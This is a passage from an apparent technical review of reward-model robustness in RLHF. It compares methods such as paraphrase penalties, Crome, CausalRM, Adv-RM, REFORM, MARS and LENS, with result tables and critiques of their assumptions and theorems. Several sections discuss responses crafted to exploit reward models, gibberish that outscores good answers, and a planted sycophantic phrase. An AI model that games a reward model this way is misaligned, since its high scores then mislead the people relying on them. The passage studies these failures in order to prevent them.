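Removing the question barely changed Qwen's scores. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar effect in two Skywork process reward models and a weaker one in two reward models built on Llama 3.1. The paper's edits were mechanical, such as deleting the question or replacing it with another, so nobody had to check them.

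To measure the practical consequences, the researchers had a language model write several solutions to each problem and the reward model pick one, then checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy averaged over four sets of maths problems, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork models and 8 for the Llama models. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole.

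| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Question replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

In the first row, removing the question reduced the gain from selection by only 0.4 points, but that gain was only 2.1 points. The Llama rows are more informative because selection added 10.4 and 8.2 points there. Removing the question reduced those gains by about a quarter, so these models produced most of the improvement without the question as input.

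This isn't necessarily an invariance error, because the oracle's ranking might not change after the edit either. All the candidates address the same problem, and a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers. A teacher could often pick the best one without seeing the question, by looking for mistakes in the working.

Replacing the question is a sharper test because none of the candidates solves the new problem. A good judge would rate them all equally low, and its pick would be no better than a random one. The Llama models came close to this, with accuracy slightly below that of no selection. Xu and colleagues found that changing the numbers in the question changed scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The models evidently compare a solution with its question when they have one. That supports the paper's claim that they reward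 consistency, but it is weaker evidence for the claim that they don't understand the problem.

Outside mathematics, a reply may contain no clue to the question. For example, the advice to take methotrexate once a day suits some patients and endangers others. Tests on worked mathematical solutions can't establish how often reward models ignore the question in such cases.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above good reference answers, so not all failures involve subtle changes of meaning.

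### Measurements that nobody has combined

These experiments do not show which of the two errors is more common. The sensitivity results come mostly from general preference models and count reversed rankings, while the invariance results come from mathematical models and record changes in score. A 16-point drop in accuracy therefore cannot be compared directly with a 0.15 drop in score.

The experiments also don't report distances in the embedding space that the reward head takes as input. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest, but it uses features from a middle layer, averaged over the response. Without these distances, it is hard to tell whether the embedding or the head caused an error.

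*HARVE* (2026) connects hidden states to the reward more directly. It subtracts the hidden state of a better response from that of a response that exploits a weakness of the reward model, then compares the difference with the head's weight vector. The cosine similarity between the average difference and the weight vector was −0.05 over all pairs and +0.24 over the pairs where the model preferred the exploiting response. The second figure has to be positive, because a linear head prefers the exploiting response exactly when the difference has a positive component along the weight vector. A cosine of 0.24 means that only about 6% of the squared length of the average difference affects the reward, and the rest lies within a level set. Benchmark labels, not new human judgements, determine which response is better.

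The distance is easy to measure. *CreativeBench* (2026), which is about creativity in programming, reports how far different types of edit moved a program's embedding in a text-embedding model. Renaming one variable moved it by a cosine distance of 0.0008, reformatting by 0.0045, and adding a long comment by 0.033. Solutions to the same task by different language models were 0.081 apart on average. Researchers could publish a similar table for a reward model's embedding.

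Settling most of these questions would require four things for every edited pair: the edit, how far the reward model's embedding moved, how much the reward changed, and people's choices before and after the edit. No study published by early December 2026 appears to combine all four. Suppose such a dataset included a change from "once a week" to "once a day" that reversed people's choice but not the reward model's. The likely cause of the model's error would be the embedding if it had moved much less than it does for harmless rewordings, but the head would be the more likely cause if the embedding had moved further.

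## Can a reward model be trained to respect both kinds of change?

Developers can try to prevent both errors during training by adding edited examples or changing the loss. The available methods train the model to keep its score the same when an edit doesn't matter to people, to change its score when the edit does matter, or both. On images, training against sensitivity errors alone increased invariance errors, whereas Balanced Adversarial Training reduced both errors in text classifiers by using both kinds of edit. Applying such a method to reward models also requires deciding which changes matter to people, and developers usually use another model for this.

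### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to resist the edits in their own benchmark, reWordBench. Their training data give each response y to a prompt x a numerical quality score s. Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ of every response, and training minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the reward to the score. The second penalises any difference between the rewards of the response and its paraphrase, with a weight α of 10. The table gives ranking accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, before and after the reWordBench edits. Chat Hard contains conversations in which the better response is hard to recognise.

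| Part | Ordinary training, unedited | Ordinary training, edited | With penalty, unedited | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on edited pairs in every part except Safety, even though the reward model had trained only on paraphrases and most of the test edits were of other kinds. Responses from a language model guided by the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against responses guided by an ordinary one. Llama-3-70B judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases.

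But accuracy on unedited pairs fell in all four parts. Wu and colleagues measure robustness by how far accuracy drops after an edit, and on Chat Hard that drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of the improvement comes from the lower starting accuracy. They argue that high accuracy on RewardBench partly reflects overfitting to its artefacts, so losing some of it may do no harm. The penalty may also have blurred distinctions that people care about. But the penalty can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy, because training on the paraphrases as ordinary examples with copied scores, without the penalty, also lowered accuracy to 67.5% on Chat Hard and 79.8% on Safety.

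The formula treats a harmless rewording the same way as an edit that changes the meaning. Suppose Llama accidentally turned "once a week" into "once a day", and the training data also included the altered reply with a score s̃ much lower than the original's score s. If training could set the two rewards freely, the best gap between them would be (s − s̃)/(1 + 2α). With α = 10, a 4-point difference would shrink to 0.19.

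In a real network, the two rewards depend on shared weights. Training can satisfy the penalty by giving less weight to the directions in which paraphrasing moves the embedding, or by moving the two embeddings together. Either could make the reward less sensitive to a change of dosage. A direct test would measure the reward gap for meaning-changing edits with and without the penalty. Wu and colleagues did not run this test, so the lower accuracy on unedited pairs is only indirect evidence that the penalty suppresses differences that matter.

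### Separate labels for separate changes

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), demands both equal and different scores. It assumes that causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, determine the quality of a response, while spurious attributes, such as length, only accompany quality in the training data. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names and edits the causal attributes:

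1. Gemini lists the causal attributes that matter for a prompt.
2. It rewrites the better response to be worse on one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The original receives the label "preferred".
3. It rewrites the worse response to be better on one attribute. The rewrite receives the label "preferred".
4. The researchers attach pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
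5. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and train on these together with the original data.

For a question about methotrexate and arthritis, Gemini might make a reply less accurate by changing "once a week" to "once a day". The reward model then learns from the label to separate the two replies. If the researchers attach the same replies to a question about baking bread and label them a tie, the model learns that the dosage matters only when it is relevant to the question. Decorrelated preference tuning also trains on contrasting rewrites, but it acts on distances between text embeddings.

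Pairs with a preference label use the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A tie adds −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two rewards, and this term is smallest when the rewards are equal. (The loss as printed gives the tie term the opposite sign, which would encourage large gaps, but the text makes the aim clear.)

Using unrelated questions means the researchers don't have to list the spurious attributes. Two responses paired with a question that neither answers still differ in length, tone and formatting, and the tie label trains the model to ignore all of these. But people may not always consider the pair a tie. If one response gives dangerous instructions and the other politely refuses, many people would prefer the refusal whatever the question was.

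The next table compares reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained on data from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from AI feedback. RRM is an earlier method that creates extra pairs by mixing in responses to other prompts.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
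| RewardBench, Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| reWordBench, average | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

The gains on reWordBench are good evidence that Crome reduces sensitivity errors, because it was not trained on those edits. The evidence on invariance errors is less direct. The large gain on Safety suggests that the model responds better to harmful content, but Srivastava and colleagues did not compare its rewards with human judgments of edits to single attributes.

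They also tried making tie pairs from paraphrases. Every kind of tie pair worked better than using no tie pairs, but paraphrases did not give the best average on either benchmark. Their explanation is that a paraphrase can accidentally change a causal attribute. The penalty used by Wu and colleagues has the same risk.

All of Crome's preference labels depend on the language model choosing attributes that people care about and editing them correctly. The paper calls this model an oracle, but it is only a substitute for people's judgement. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, in a version that compares two responses directly, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2. They take the remaining lead as evidence that the method's gains don't come only from the stronger model's knowledge. The smaller lead suggests that the quality of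 the edits matters a good deal.

A theorem supports Crome under these idealised conditions:

- Each attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on causal attributes, through a quadratic formula with few terms.
- The learned reward is also quadratic, but it may use spurious attributes.
- Causal attributes do not influence spurious ones.
- Each rewrite flips one causal attribute and leaves the other causal attributes unchanged.

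A regression that favours few terms can then approximately recover the true formula from m edited pairs. With k causal and ℓ spurious attributes, the error bound depends on ℓ only through √(log(k + ℓ)/m). If k is small, going from a thousand to a million spurious attributes only doubles the number of pairs needed to keep this term constant.

The fourth condition often fails, because adding a missing fact usually makes a response longer. The paper acknowledges that causal edits can change spurious attributes, and the tie pairs are partly meant to correct for this. The last condition is more important, because the proof assumes that someone can identify the causal attributes and change them one at a time. A language model that wrongly treats methotrexate as a daily drug might change the weekly reply to a daily one and count the change as an improvement. The label would then train the reward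 model to prefer the dangerous version, and more such pairs would reinforce the error.

### Splitting the embedding

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original preference pairs and changes how the model uses the embedding. Its method, CausalRM, computes a causal vector and a non-causal vector from the embedding, and a linear head computes the reward from the causal vector alone.

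Like the image classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, CausalRM uses adversarial training. A second head learns to predict preferences from the non-causal part. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradient from this head, so the rest of the network learns to make that head's predictions worse. CausalRM also has a decoder that reconstructs the original embedding from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information. Further penalties limit how much information each part carries.

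CausalRM is trained without labels for which attributes are spurious, and its objective alone doesn't guarantee that it ignores them. Suppose longer responses usually win in the training data. Length then helps the second head predict preferences, so training removes it from the non-causal part. The decoder still needs that information, which favors encoding length in the causal part, where the reward head can use it. The penalty on the causal part discourages this, but a cue that fits the labels well may lower the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds.

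To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions in their maths test sets by length and averaged the rewards in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The other reward models gave noticeably lower rewards to longer solutions. Because each group contained different solutions, the test does not show how lengthening a particular solution changes its reward.

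The test for sycophancy used a fixed opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". The researchers added it to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. If they added it to each response independently, the preferred response was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one response had it. In the test data, they added it to 30% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones.

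Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 points for CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier method, limits the information in the embedding without splitting it, so much of the protection may come from limiting information rather than from the split. The test also covers only one phrase, whereas sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

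On clean data, CausalRM was more accurate than ordinary training, scoring 72.3% against 70.6% on dialogue and 70.1% against 67.9% on maths, so it did not generally suppress useful information. However, these averages would barely change if it lost a rare but decisive distinction, such as the one between a weekly and a daily dose.

### Learning from failures

Some methods search for responses that a reward model scores wrongly and add them to the training data. The source of the label matters especially here, because a pair with a wrong label also looks like a reward model error. Suppose 5% of candidate pairs have the wrong label, and the reward model disagrees with the label on 20% of the correctly labelled pairs and 80% of the wrongly labelled ones. If the researchers keep only the disagreements, the share of wrong labels rises to 17%. Crome's filter carries the same risk.

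In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model to identify real failures. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores poorly. Each of these becomes the rejected response in a new pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average reward becomes the preferred one. The resulting preference label is wrong if the second reward model made the mistake, perhaps by scoring an unusual but good answer too low. The method also misses failures where both models overrate a bad response.

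Bukharin and colleagues had four human annotators judge 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which attack had produced a response. The annotators disagreed with the reward model and preferred the ordinary response in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. They may have considered the two responses equally good in some of the remaining pairs. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, Llama 405B chose the ordinary response only 24% of the time, so it would have been a poor substitute for human annotators.

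The labels probably held up this well because many of the adversarial responses were obviously bad, either poorly written or partly meaningless. In a separate experiment that used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, disagreement between two weaker reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. The same approach would therefore be a poor way to label two fluent replies that differ only in a dosage.

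With about 1,000 of these pairs in the training data, reinforcement learning could continue for two to three times as many steps before the language model's responses deteriorated. Adding more pairs made the results worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to each other. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that labels each response according to which model wrote it. REFORM trains one language model on the preference data and another on the same data with every label reversed. It steers the first towards responses that the reward model scores low and the second towards responses that the reward model scores high. It then labels the first model's responses as good and the second's as bad, regardless of their scores.

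Steering can change the quality of a response as well as its reward, which would make the label wrong. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, and the steered model writes a rambling, misspelled refusal. REFORM counts this refusal as better than a reply that suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins. People judging harmlessness would probably agree, but people judging helpfulness or clarity might not. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check whether new responses were about as harmful as the originals, and they suggest that another round of human labelling would make the data more reliable.

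After retraining on the combined data, their reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, although slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on 512 unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% for one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% for the other. Continuing to train the second reward model on only the new pairs instead reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The original comparisons are evidently necessary to preserve what the model had learned about ordinary responses.

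### Do small margins make labels fragile?

REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. *MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) concentrates on the pairs the model can barely separate. A pair's margin Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. MARS divides a fixed budget of paraphrases among the pairs in proportion to exp(−τ|Δ|), where τ controls how strongly it favours small margins. At τ = 1, a pair with a margin of 0 gets about seven times as many paraphrases as one with a margin of 2. Because the formula uses only the size of the margin, not its sign, a pair that the model ranks wrongly but very confidently also gets few paraphrases.

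The preferred response and each of its paraphrases count as preferred to the rejected response and each of its paraphrases. With three paraphrases of each response, one human label becomes 16 labelled pairs. A paraphrase that reverses people's preference makes some of these labels wrong, while a mistake in the original label probably makes nearly all of them wrong.

The statistical argument for small margins is that they increase the curvature of the loss, so the data determine the weights more precisely. With a linear head, each pair adds curvature in proportion to σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.10 at a margin of 2. But the curvature does not depend on which response is labelled "preferred", so the paper's theorem would hold even if every copied label were wrong. The theorem also assumes that all human-labelled pairs have larger margins than the new ones. Bhattacharjee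 and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since MARS works by finding human-labelled pairs with small margins.

How easily an edit reverses people's preference depends on their margin, not the model's. If 55% of people prefer A to B, the gap in Bradley–Terry utility is 0.2, and a paraphrase that makes A worse by 0.3 reverses the preference. If 90% prefer A, the gap is 2.2, and the same paraphrase does not reverse the preference. If the reward model's margins resemble people's, MARS makes most of its copies where copied labels are least reliable. But the model's margin can also be small because it fails to reflect a difference that is obvious to people, such as a weekly versus a daily dose. Any competent paraphrase would then preserve the label, and the additional pairs would be useful.

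*Less is More* (2025) offers some evidence that a model's margin is an unreliable guide. It finds that margins from a separate reward model diverge from those implied by a language model's own probabilities. It therefore gives low priority to any pair with a small margin on either measure, which is nearly the opposite of what MARS does. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a compromise that trains the reward model to separate clearly different responses by a wide margin and similar ones by a narrow margin.

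MARS produced reward models that were more accurate on three datasets than those trained with evenly distributed paraphrases. Language models trained with the MARS reward models won 51% to 58% of comparisons, as judged by a small language model. Any wrong labels were therefore not common enough to cancel the benefit. They could still be more common at small margins, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report how often people accept the copied labels at different margins.

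MARS selects which pairs to augment but does not require the augmentations to be paraphrases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the same budget could go to perturbed embeddings, which would leave people no new text to judge.

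## How are preference pairs made in embedding space, and do they help?

LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis), Tao and colleagues' method for perturbing embeddings, is meant for developers who have few human comparisons. These developers usually have a language model write more responses and a second model label them, as in *West-of-N* (2024), where a preference model judges each new pair. Both steps are slow because large models must write and read all the text. LENS uses a network with half a million parameters to turn existing embeddings into slightly different ones, and it reuses the human labels.

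### The algorithm

The network is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses each vector into a distribution of short codes, described by a mean and a spread, and its decoder learns to rebuild the vector from any code drawn from that distribution. Nearby codes then decode to similar vectors, so a slightly altered code should give a plausible new vector.

LENS has five steps:

1. A frozen language model computes the last-layer embedding of each prompt and response. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
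2. The VAE learns to compress these embeddings into codes of 16 numbers and to rebuild them.
3. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each code several times and keeps the likeliest results.
4. The decoder turns these codes into new embeddings. If the original response was the preferred one, its new embeddings count as preferred, and likewise for rejected responses.
5. A small reward head trains on the old and new pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

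The VAE's training minimises the average over preference pairs of

L(e⁺) + L(e⁻) − γW(q⁺, q⁻).

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and q⁺ and q⁻ are their clouds of codes. L is the reconstruction error plus β times a term that keeps each cloud close to a standard Gaussian. W is the Wasserstein distance between the clouds, which for these Gaussians is the square root of |μ⁺ − μ⁻|² + |s⁺ − s⁻|², where μ is a cloud's mean and s its spread. Subtracting W pushes preferred and rejected responses apart, even when people only slightly preferred one to the other.

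Step 3 treats a code as "likely" if it is close to the centre of the original embedding's cloud, so it mostly discards large perturbations. It doesn't check whether any text would produce the decoded embedding, or which response people would choose.

Compression alone also changes the embeddings. The decoder's outputs lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so it cannot reproduce most embeddings exactly, even without noise. If the dosage in a reply about methotrexate hardly affects the reconstruction error, the VAE can discard that information, and the weekly and daily replies may decode to almost the same vector.

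### Which responses form a pair?

As printed, the paper's equation for the augmented dataset pairs every preferred embedding, old or new, with every rejected one, whether or not they share a prompt. With 1,000 prompts, 99.9% of the pairs would combine responses to different prompts, such as a reply about methotrexate and a reply about baking bread.

When a pair combines a preferred response to one prompt with a rejected response to another, nobody has compared the two. The original labels don't settle which is better, because people only compared responses to the same prompt. Even if people always label correctly and responses to all prompts come from the same distribution of quality, the preferred response will be worse than the rejected one in one sixth of these pairs, because that is how often both responses to the first prompt are worse than both responses to the second. The error rate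 is higher if some prompts tend to get better responses than others.

The experiments may not have followed the equation literally. At 8 times augmentation, the equation would produce 64 million pairs from 1,000, whereas the paper's theory assumes 8,000 and its proof traces each synthetic pair to a single original pair. The guide to the released code, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, mentions "noisy sample pairs" but doesn't specify how the program matches them, so it is unclear whether pairs matched across different prompts contributed to the published results.

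Comparisons between responses to different prompts can be legitimate training data if an annotator makes them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses such comparisons, using gold reward models to simulate the annotators. If LENS follows its equation, it instead infers the label from two separate comparisons.

### Results with 1,000 human comparisons

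Tao and colleagues took 1,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF, which contains human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. To test a reward model, they generated 16 responses to each test prompt and used the reward model to select one. A gold reward model from the Skywork family then scored the selected response. The table gives the average score, with columns for the size of the training set relative to the original 1,000 pairs.

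| Source of extra pairs | HH-RLHF, 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | TL;DR, 1× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, only the head trained | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian sampling of new embeddings | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
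| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

At 8×, LENS beat the best text-based method by 0.27 on HH-RLHF and 0.25 on TL;DR. (The paper's prose gives LENS's scores as 2.17 and 1.46, which barely changes these gaps.) If we read Skywork's scores as Bradley–Terry scores, a gap of 0.27 means people would choose the higher-scoring response about 57% of the time. The method in the second row is the closest comparison because it also trains only a head on frozen embeddings, and LENS beat it by 0.47 on HH-RLHF.

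The text-based methods in the first two rows also had an advantage, because their new responses were labelled by a reward model trained on the full datasets, each with over 100,000 pairs, while LENS had only the 1,000 original labels. LENS was much faster, taking 0.2 hours instead of 3.6 to generate the pairs for 8× augmentation.

The gain held across different language models and amounts of data. At 4×, LENS did better than text-based augmentation with all six language models tested, from Gemma-2B to Qwen-2.5-14B. With only 100 original pairs, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, and it still helped with 50,000.

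Gaussian sampling treats embeddings as normally distributed and draws new ones from that distribution. Its scores fell as the number of synthetic pairs grew, so a larger training set does not help by itself. Adding noise directly to embeddings gave little or no improvement, but the paper doesn't report how much noise this control used. Tao and colleagues tried several noise levels for LENS, and a fair comparison would also try several for direct noise.

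They also used two reward models to choose training examples for a language model, again taking the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 preferred the output of the language model trained on examples chosen with LENS in 61% of comparisons, against 39% for the text-based alternative. That alternative's reported reward of 1.62 matches the head-only row at 4×, which suggests that this comparison did not use the stronger, fully trained baseline.

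### Why the label-specific layers matter

The encoder has separate final layers for preferred and rejected responses, so the same embedding can get different codes depending on whether people preferred or rejected the response. The Wasserstein term encourages these layers to place the codes far apart. A new embedding may therefore carry information from the label that the original embedding lacked.

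This seems to account for much of the gain. In the ablation experiments, the score at 4× augmentation was 1.96. It fell to 1.47 when preferred and rejected responses shared all the layers, barely above the 1.43 without augmentation, and to 1.35 when they shared none. LENS may therefore work partly by moving embeddings in directions associated with being preferred or rejected, as well as by adding random variation around them.

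Such a move could make a copied label safer if the direction reflects what people care about, but it could also exaggerate a spurious cue. If preferred responses in the 1,000 pairs tend to be longer, the new preferred embeddings may resemble those of even longer responses. Too much separation also hurt performance, with scores highest at a weight γ of 0.1 and lower at 0.5 and 1.0. Tao and colleagues suggest that strong separation makes the synthetic pairs too easy for the reward head to learn anything from them.

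### Do higher scores mean that the labels are right?

The amount of noise in the code clearly affected the HH-RLHF score at 4×, which was 1.63 at a variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01 and 1.51 at 1.0. Tao and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.001 to a lack of diversity, and the one at 1.0 to unrealistic embeddings and labels that no longer hold. The experiment can't separate these last two causes, since an unrealistic embedding could harm training even with a sensible label.

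Noise with a variance of 1.0 is as spread out as the standard Gaussian that the VAE uses as its reference for all codes. With that much noise added, a code should retain little of the original response, and many copied labels should be unreliable. Yet the score was slightly above 1.43. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is a reason not to treat a gain in score as proof that the labels are valid.

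(The paper reports the noise in its main experiments inconsistently, as a variance of 0.01 in one appendix and a standard deviation of 0.01 in another. The example in deeplearning-wisc's code guide also uses a standard deviation of 0.01. That would make the perturbations ten times shorter, and smaller than any in the noise experiment.)

Noise can improve a reward head even if nobody would endorse the labels. Suppose the head is linear with weight vector w, and we add independent noise of variance v in every direction to both embeddings in a pair. If the original difference in reward is Δ, the loss averaged over the noise is approximately

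−log σ(Δ) + v|w|²σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

The second term penalises a long weight vector. Such a penalty often helps when data are scarce, because it stops the head from relying heavily on accidental patterns. The formula does not include people's opinions of the perturbed embeddings.

In LENS the noise passes through the decoder, so the penalty applies mainly to directions in which the decoder's output varies, and the head learns to change its score less along those directions. This reduces sensitivity errors if changes along them don't affect what people prefer, but creates invariance errors if they do.

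Training can also tolerate some wrong labels. If a random fraction f of labels is flipped, the pooled probability p that people prefer A becomes (1 − 2f)p + f. With f = 20%, a 90% preference becomes 74%. As long as f is below 50%, the flips don't change which response is more likely to be preferred, so with enough data the head could still learn the right ranking. In practice, though, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) finds that high rates of random flips significantly reduce performance in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

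The same paper corrects the loss for flipped labels and extends the method to reward models, but it assumes the flip rate is known. For augmented pairs, the flip rate is one minus the label validity, and Tao and colleagues did not measure label validity with people. In their closest check, a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs ranked 93.9% of synthetic pairs in the original order.

Label errors in augmented pairs are also unlikely to be random. If the VAE does not preserve dosages precisely, the wrong labels will cluster on pairs where the preference depends on the dosage, and they would hardly affect an average score over general chat prompts.

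The results make it unlikely that most of LENS's labels are wrong. At 8×, seven eighths of the pairs are synthetic, so if most of their labels were wrong, the head should have learned to choose bad responses. But the results don't distinguish a label validity of 95% from one of 80%. One test would be to flip 10% of the synthetic labels and retrain. If the score barely changes, it isn't sensitive enough to measure label validity.

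The gold reward is also not the same as human preference. In one of the paper's examples, a Reddit user asks whether a "2+1" rule for renting in Portland is a law or a guideline. The model trained with LENS chose a summary that ends with stray quotation marks and the words "Stuff to do". Skywork scored this summary −0.8 and the one chosen without augmentation −2.3. The second summary also has stray punctuation, but it states the question more precisely, so people could reasonably prefer it.

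### Other ways to assign the label

Copying a preference label to an altered embedding is easier to defend when the embedding still comes from the same text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest perturbations for MARS that include dropout, which switches off random units in a network, so two passes over the same response give slightly different embeddings. The original comparison still applies to the response, but the altered embedding may be close to that of a text people would judge differently.

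Label copying in preference learning is older than LENS. *SURF* (2022), which learns rewards from comparisons of behaviour clips, crops both clips and keeps the label, on the intuition that people "may keep their relative preferences" for slightly shifted or resized versions. A crop could remove the moment that decided the comparison, such as a robot falling over. But people can watch the cropped clips and judge them again, which they can't do with a perturbed embedding.

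Labels can also change along with the data. *MixPro* (2023), a method for text classification, averages two hidden vectors with weights λ and 1 − λ and averages their labels in the same proportion. One could adapt this to preferences by mixing the embeddings of a preferred and a rejected response. With a linear head, an equal mixture has a reward midway between the two. If people chose the preferred response over the rejected one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, the mixture's gap over the rejected response would be 1, and it should win 73% of the time. Using 73% as a soft label is correct only if people's utility also changes linearly between the two embeddings.

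*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models that answer questions about images, using pairs in which the original image is always the winner. The other image in each pair is made by replacing part of the original with part of another image, with the model's attention used to choose the regions. Training then makes the correct answer more probable with the original image than with the mixed one. The required margin is 1 − λ, where λ reflects how much of the original remains. The original counts as the winner even when people would accept the answer equally for both images, for example when the question is about the colour of a car that the mixing left untouched.

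A language model's representations can be used to estimate how strong the preference is in an existing pair. *LEGEND* finds a direction in representation space that corresponds to safety and uses it to annotate the margin, or how much safer one response is than the other. Both responses are real texts, so people can check these margins.

Two methods use internal representations to guide text generation. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) produces training data for safety detectors by changing a language model's hidden states as it writes, which pushes the output towards a chosen concept. The obvious label for each text is the chosen concept, but that label is wrong whenever the steering fails. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features missing from a dataset, then uses those features to guide the synthesis of new examples. Generating text loses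 most of the time that LENS saves, but people can read a sample and correct its labels before training.

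## Do the mathematical guarantees show that people would agree with the labels?

Tao and colleagues support LENS with two theorems, which they present in their abstract as guarantees that the synthetic pairs "approximately preserve original preference ordering" and improve the reward model. The ordering in Theorem 1 comes from a reward head. If it came from people, the theorem would largely settle whether the copied labels are valid.

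### How far can the reward gap shrink?

Take an original pair with embeddings e⁺ (preferred) and e⁻ (rejected), and let ê⁺ and ê⁻ be the synthetic embeddings that LENS makes from them. Let r\* be the best reward head that anyone could train on such embeddings. Theorem 1 needs three assumptions:

- The decoder is Lipschitz with constant L_g, meaning that moving a code by a distance s moves the decoded embedding by at most L_g·s.
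- The head r\* is Hölder continuous, meaning that moving an embedding by a distance s changes its reward by at most L_r·s^α, for some α between 0 and 1.
- Encoding an embedding and decoding it again without noise moves it by at most ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

r\*(ê⁺) − r\*(ê⁻) ≥ r\*(e⁺) − r\*(e⁻) − 2L_r(L_g·t + ε)^α,

where t = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ)), σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of entries in a code.

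In the proof, the noise moves neither code by more than t, with probability at least 1 − δ. The decoder stretches each move by a factor of at most L_g, and reconstruction adds at most ε, so each embedding moves by at most L_g·t + ε. Each reward therefore changes by at most L_r(L_g·t + ε)^α. In the worst case, the preferred response's reward falls by that much and the rejected response's reward rises by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

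The theorem guarantees the ordering only if the original gap is larger than the last term. LENS uses codes with 16 entries, and the paper reports a reconstruction error of 0.83. With δ = 0.05 and a noise deviation of 0.1, t is about 0.64. The paper's appendix on these quantities gives no values for L_r, L_g or α. If we set all three to 1 for illustration, the gap can shrink by up to 2(0.64 + 0.83), or about 2.9. The average gap in the original pairs was 2.86, so the theorem would not guarantee the ordering of even an average pair. The paper also gives the noise deviation as 0.01. That value lowers t to about 0.06 and the maximum shrinkage to about 1.8, most of which comes from the reconstruction error.

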